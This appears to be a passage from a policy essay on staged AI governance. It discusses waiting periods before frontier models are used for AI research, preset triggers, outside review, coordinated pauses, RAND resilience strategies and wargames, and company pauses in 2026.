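Anthropic has adopted a version of Amodei's waiting period as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it won't use the model for research on improving future AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a model of AI progress to estimate the waiting period's effect.

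*Median delays estimated by Lifland*

| | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are highly uncertain. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Anthropic also delayed a large training run by six weeks while its other research continued. In Lifland's model, this delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

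In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even if AI needed six more generations to reach the dangerous level, as Häggström assumes, the waits would total only 84 days. Lifland also wants a longer wait but sees some value in practising the technique. A company that has never kept its best model out of its own research may find it hard to start when the danger is greater.

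### Design choices and their costs

The theory and the revisions suggest several ways to make a staged AI policy more dependable, each with a drawback.

One approach is to record the original options and the reasons for choosing among them. Anthropic keeps some of this record in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), which archives completed and changed goals, such as a February 2026 plan to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards. The entry includes the target date, the company's confidence at the time and the date it met the goal. To identify a regret reversal, an outsider would also need to know which options the company rejected and how it expected each to turn out in each future. Competitors would find that useful too, so a company might share it only with outside reviewers.

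Planners can also commit to triggers before the evidence arrives, which makes it harder to choose a threshold that suits the result, but they may commit to the wrong one. Mengesha notes that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while misses let harm build up unnoticed. Anthropic abandoned its preselected tests because better ones kept appearing. A company could specify the dangerous capability in advance and let independent experts choose the latest test for it, though it would then have to trust their choice.

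A policy can state what evidence would permit a revision. OpenAI's proposed limits partly do this, since developers could move past the first one only after reaching a monitoring milestone. Kolt and colleagues warn that rules that try to anticipate every contingency will fail in a system as unpredictable as AI, and they defend some use of open-ended standards. Listing reasons that *don't* justify a change may be easier. Anthropic says in its policy that it will try to avoid weakening a roadmap goal merely because it can't achieve it, though the company is still left to judge its own motives.

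Another option is to give someone else the authority to act. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't stop a release. Amodei wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal use. Lifland agrees, but expects the judgements to be contested because the science of risk assessment is weak.

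An outside authority doesn't prevent reversals if it recalculates maximum regret at each stage. In the AI table with 10% error rates, an agency that did this would restrict after a quiet signpost, just as the government would. Limiting the agency to deciding whether the signpost had crossed the trigger would prevent the reversal, but then the agency couldn't correct a badly chosen trigger.

Finally, a government can keep it feasible to restrict AI later. Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Pausing would require several well-resourced companies to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who oversees it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. They are unlikely to settle all this in the weeks after an alarm. Preparing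 early shortens the lead time. For a regret-minimiser, it also keeps a strict option on the menu; if that option lapsed, riskier ones could start to look better. But someone has to pay for inspectors, records and agreements that may never be needed.

### Early rules, waiting and discretion

Kolt and colleagues argue for acting early, comparing AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. More information normally strengthens the case for a well-chosen restriction, but here the restriction may no longer work by the time the information arrives. In the AI table, this would mean that restricting late carries a large loss in the dangerous state. The argument is weaker for harms that a regulator can still contain after they appear.

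Lifland goes further and wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because the technology has great benefits. He also believes companies can build it safely. Lifland thinks building it safely would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

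The case for waiting is that an early rule may address the wrong problem. In June, Amodei acknowledged that this had been a difficulty, because AI's radical effects had not yet appeared and nobody knew exactly what form they would take. Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy offers a way to prepare without choosing between racing ahead and slowing down. It draws on the arrangements that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. Both measures could be useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly. But because the strategy doesn't restrict AI, a government that followed only this strategy could still lose the chance to restrict AI later.

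Other RAND researchers also emphasise resilience. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between the United States and China, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) explores scenarios with different levels of loss from AI risks and suggests that even a small lead in resilience could compound into a decisive competitive advantage.

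RAND has also tested how people might respond to a signpost. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of an exercise in which participants advised a fictional US government. They first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it. Participants had to judge whether such technical claims were true, and their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who expected whoever reached AGI first to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. The exercise suggests that people who agree on a signpost may still disagree about what to do, though it doesn't show which response would have worked best.

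Under Mengesha's proposed registry, a public authority would maintain a set of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans before a crisis. This applies the stress-testing of Robust Decision Making to several organisations at once. Mengesha expects companies to resist, because published triggers reduce their freedom to respond to competitors.

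Anthropic argues for keeping that freedom. It found lists of required safeguards too rigid for future models and now prefers to ask whether a developer can make a strong argument that its system is safe. Its record in 2026 gives this position some support. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause training, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, which Altman and Brockman said put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

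A company that can pause at its own discretion can also resume whenever it chooses. OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, should ultimately set the rules and safeguards. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).
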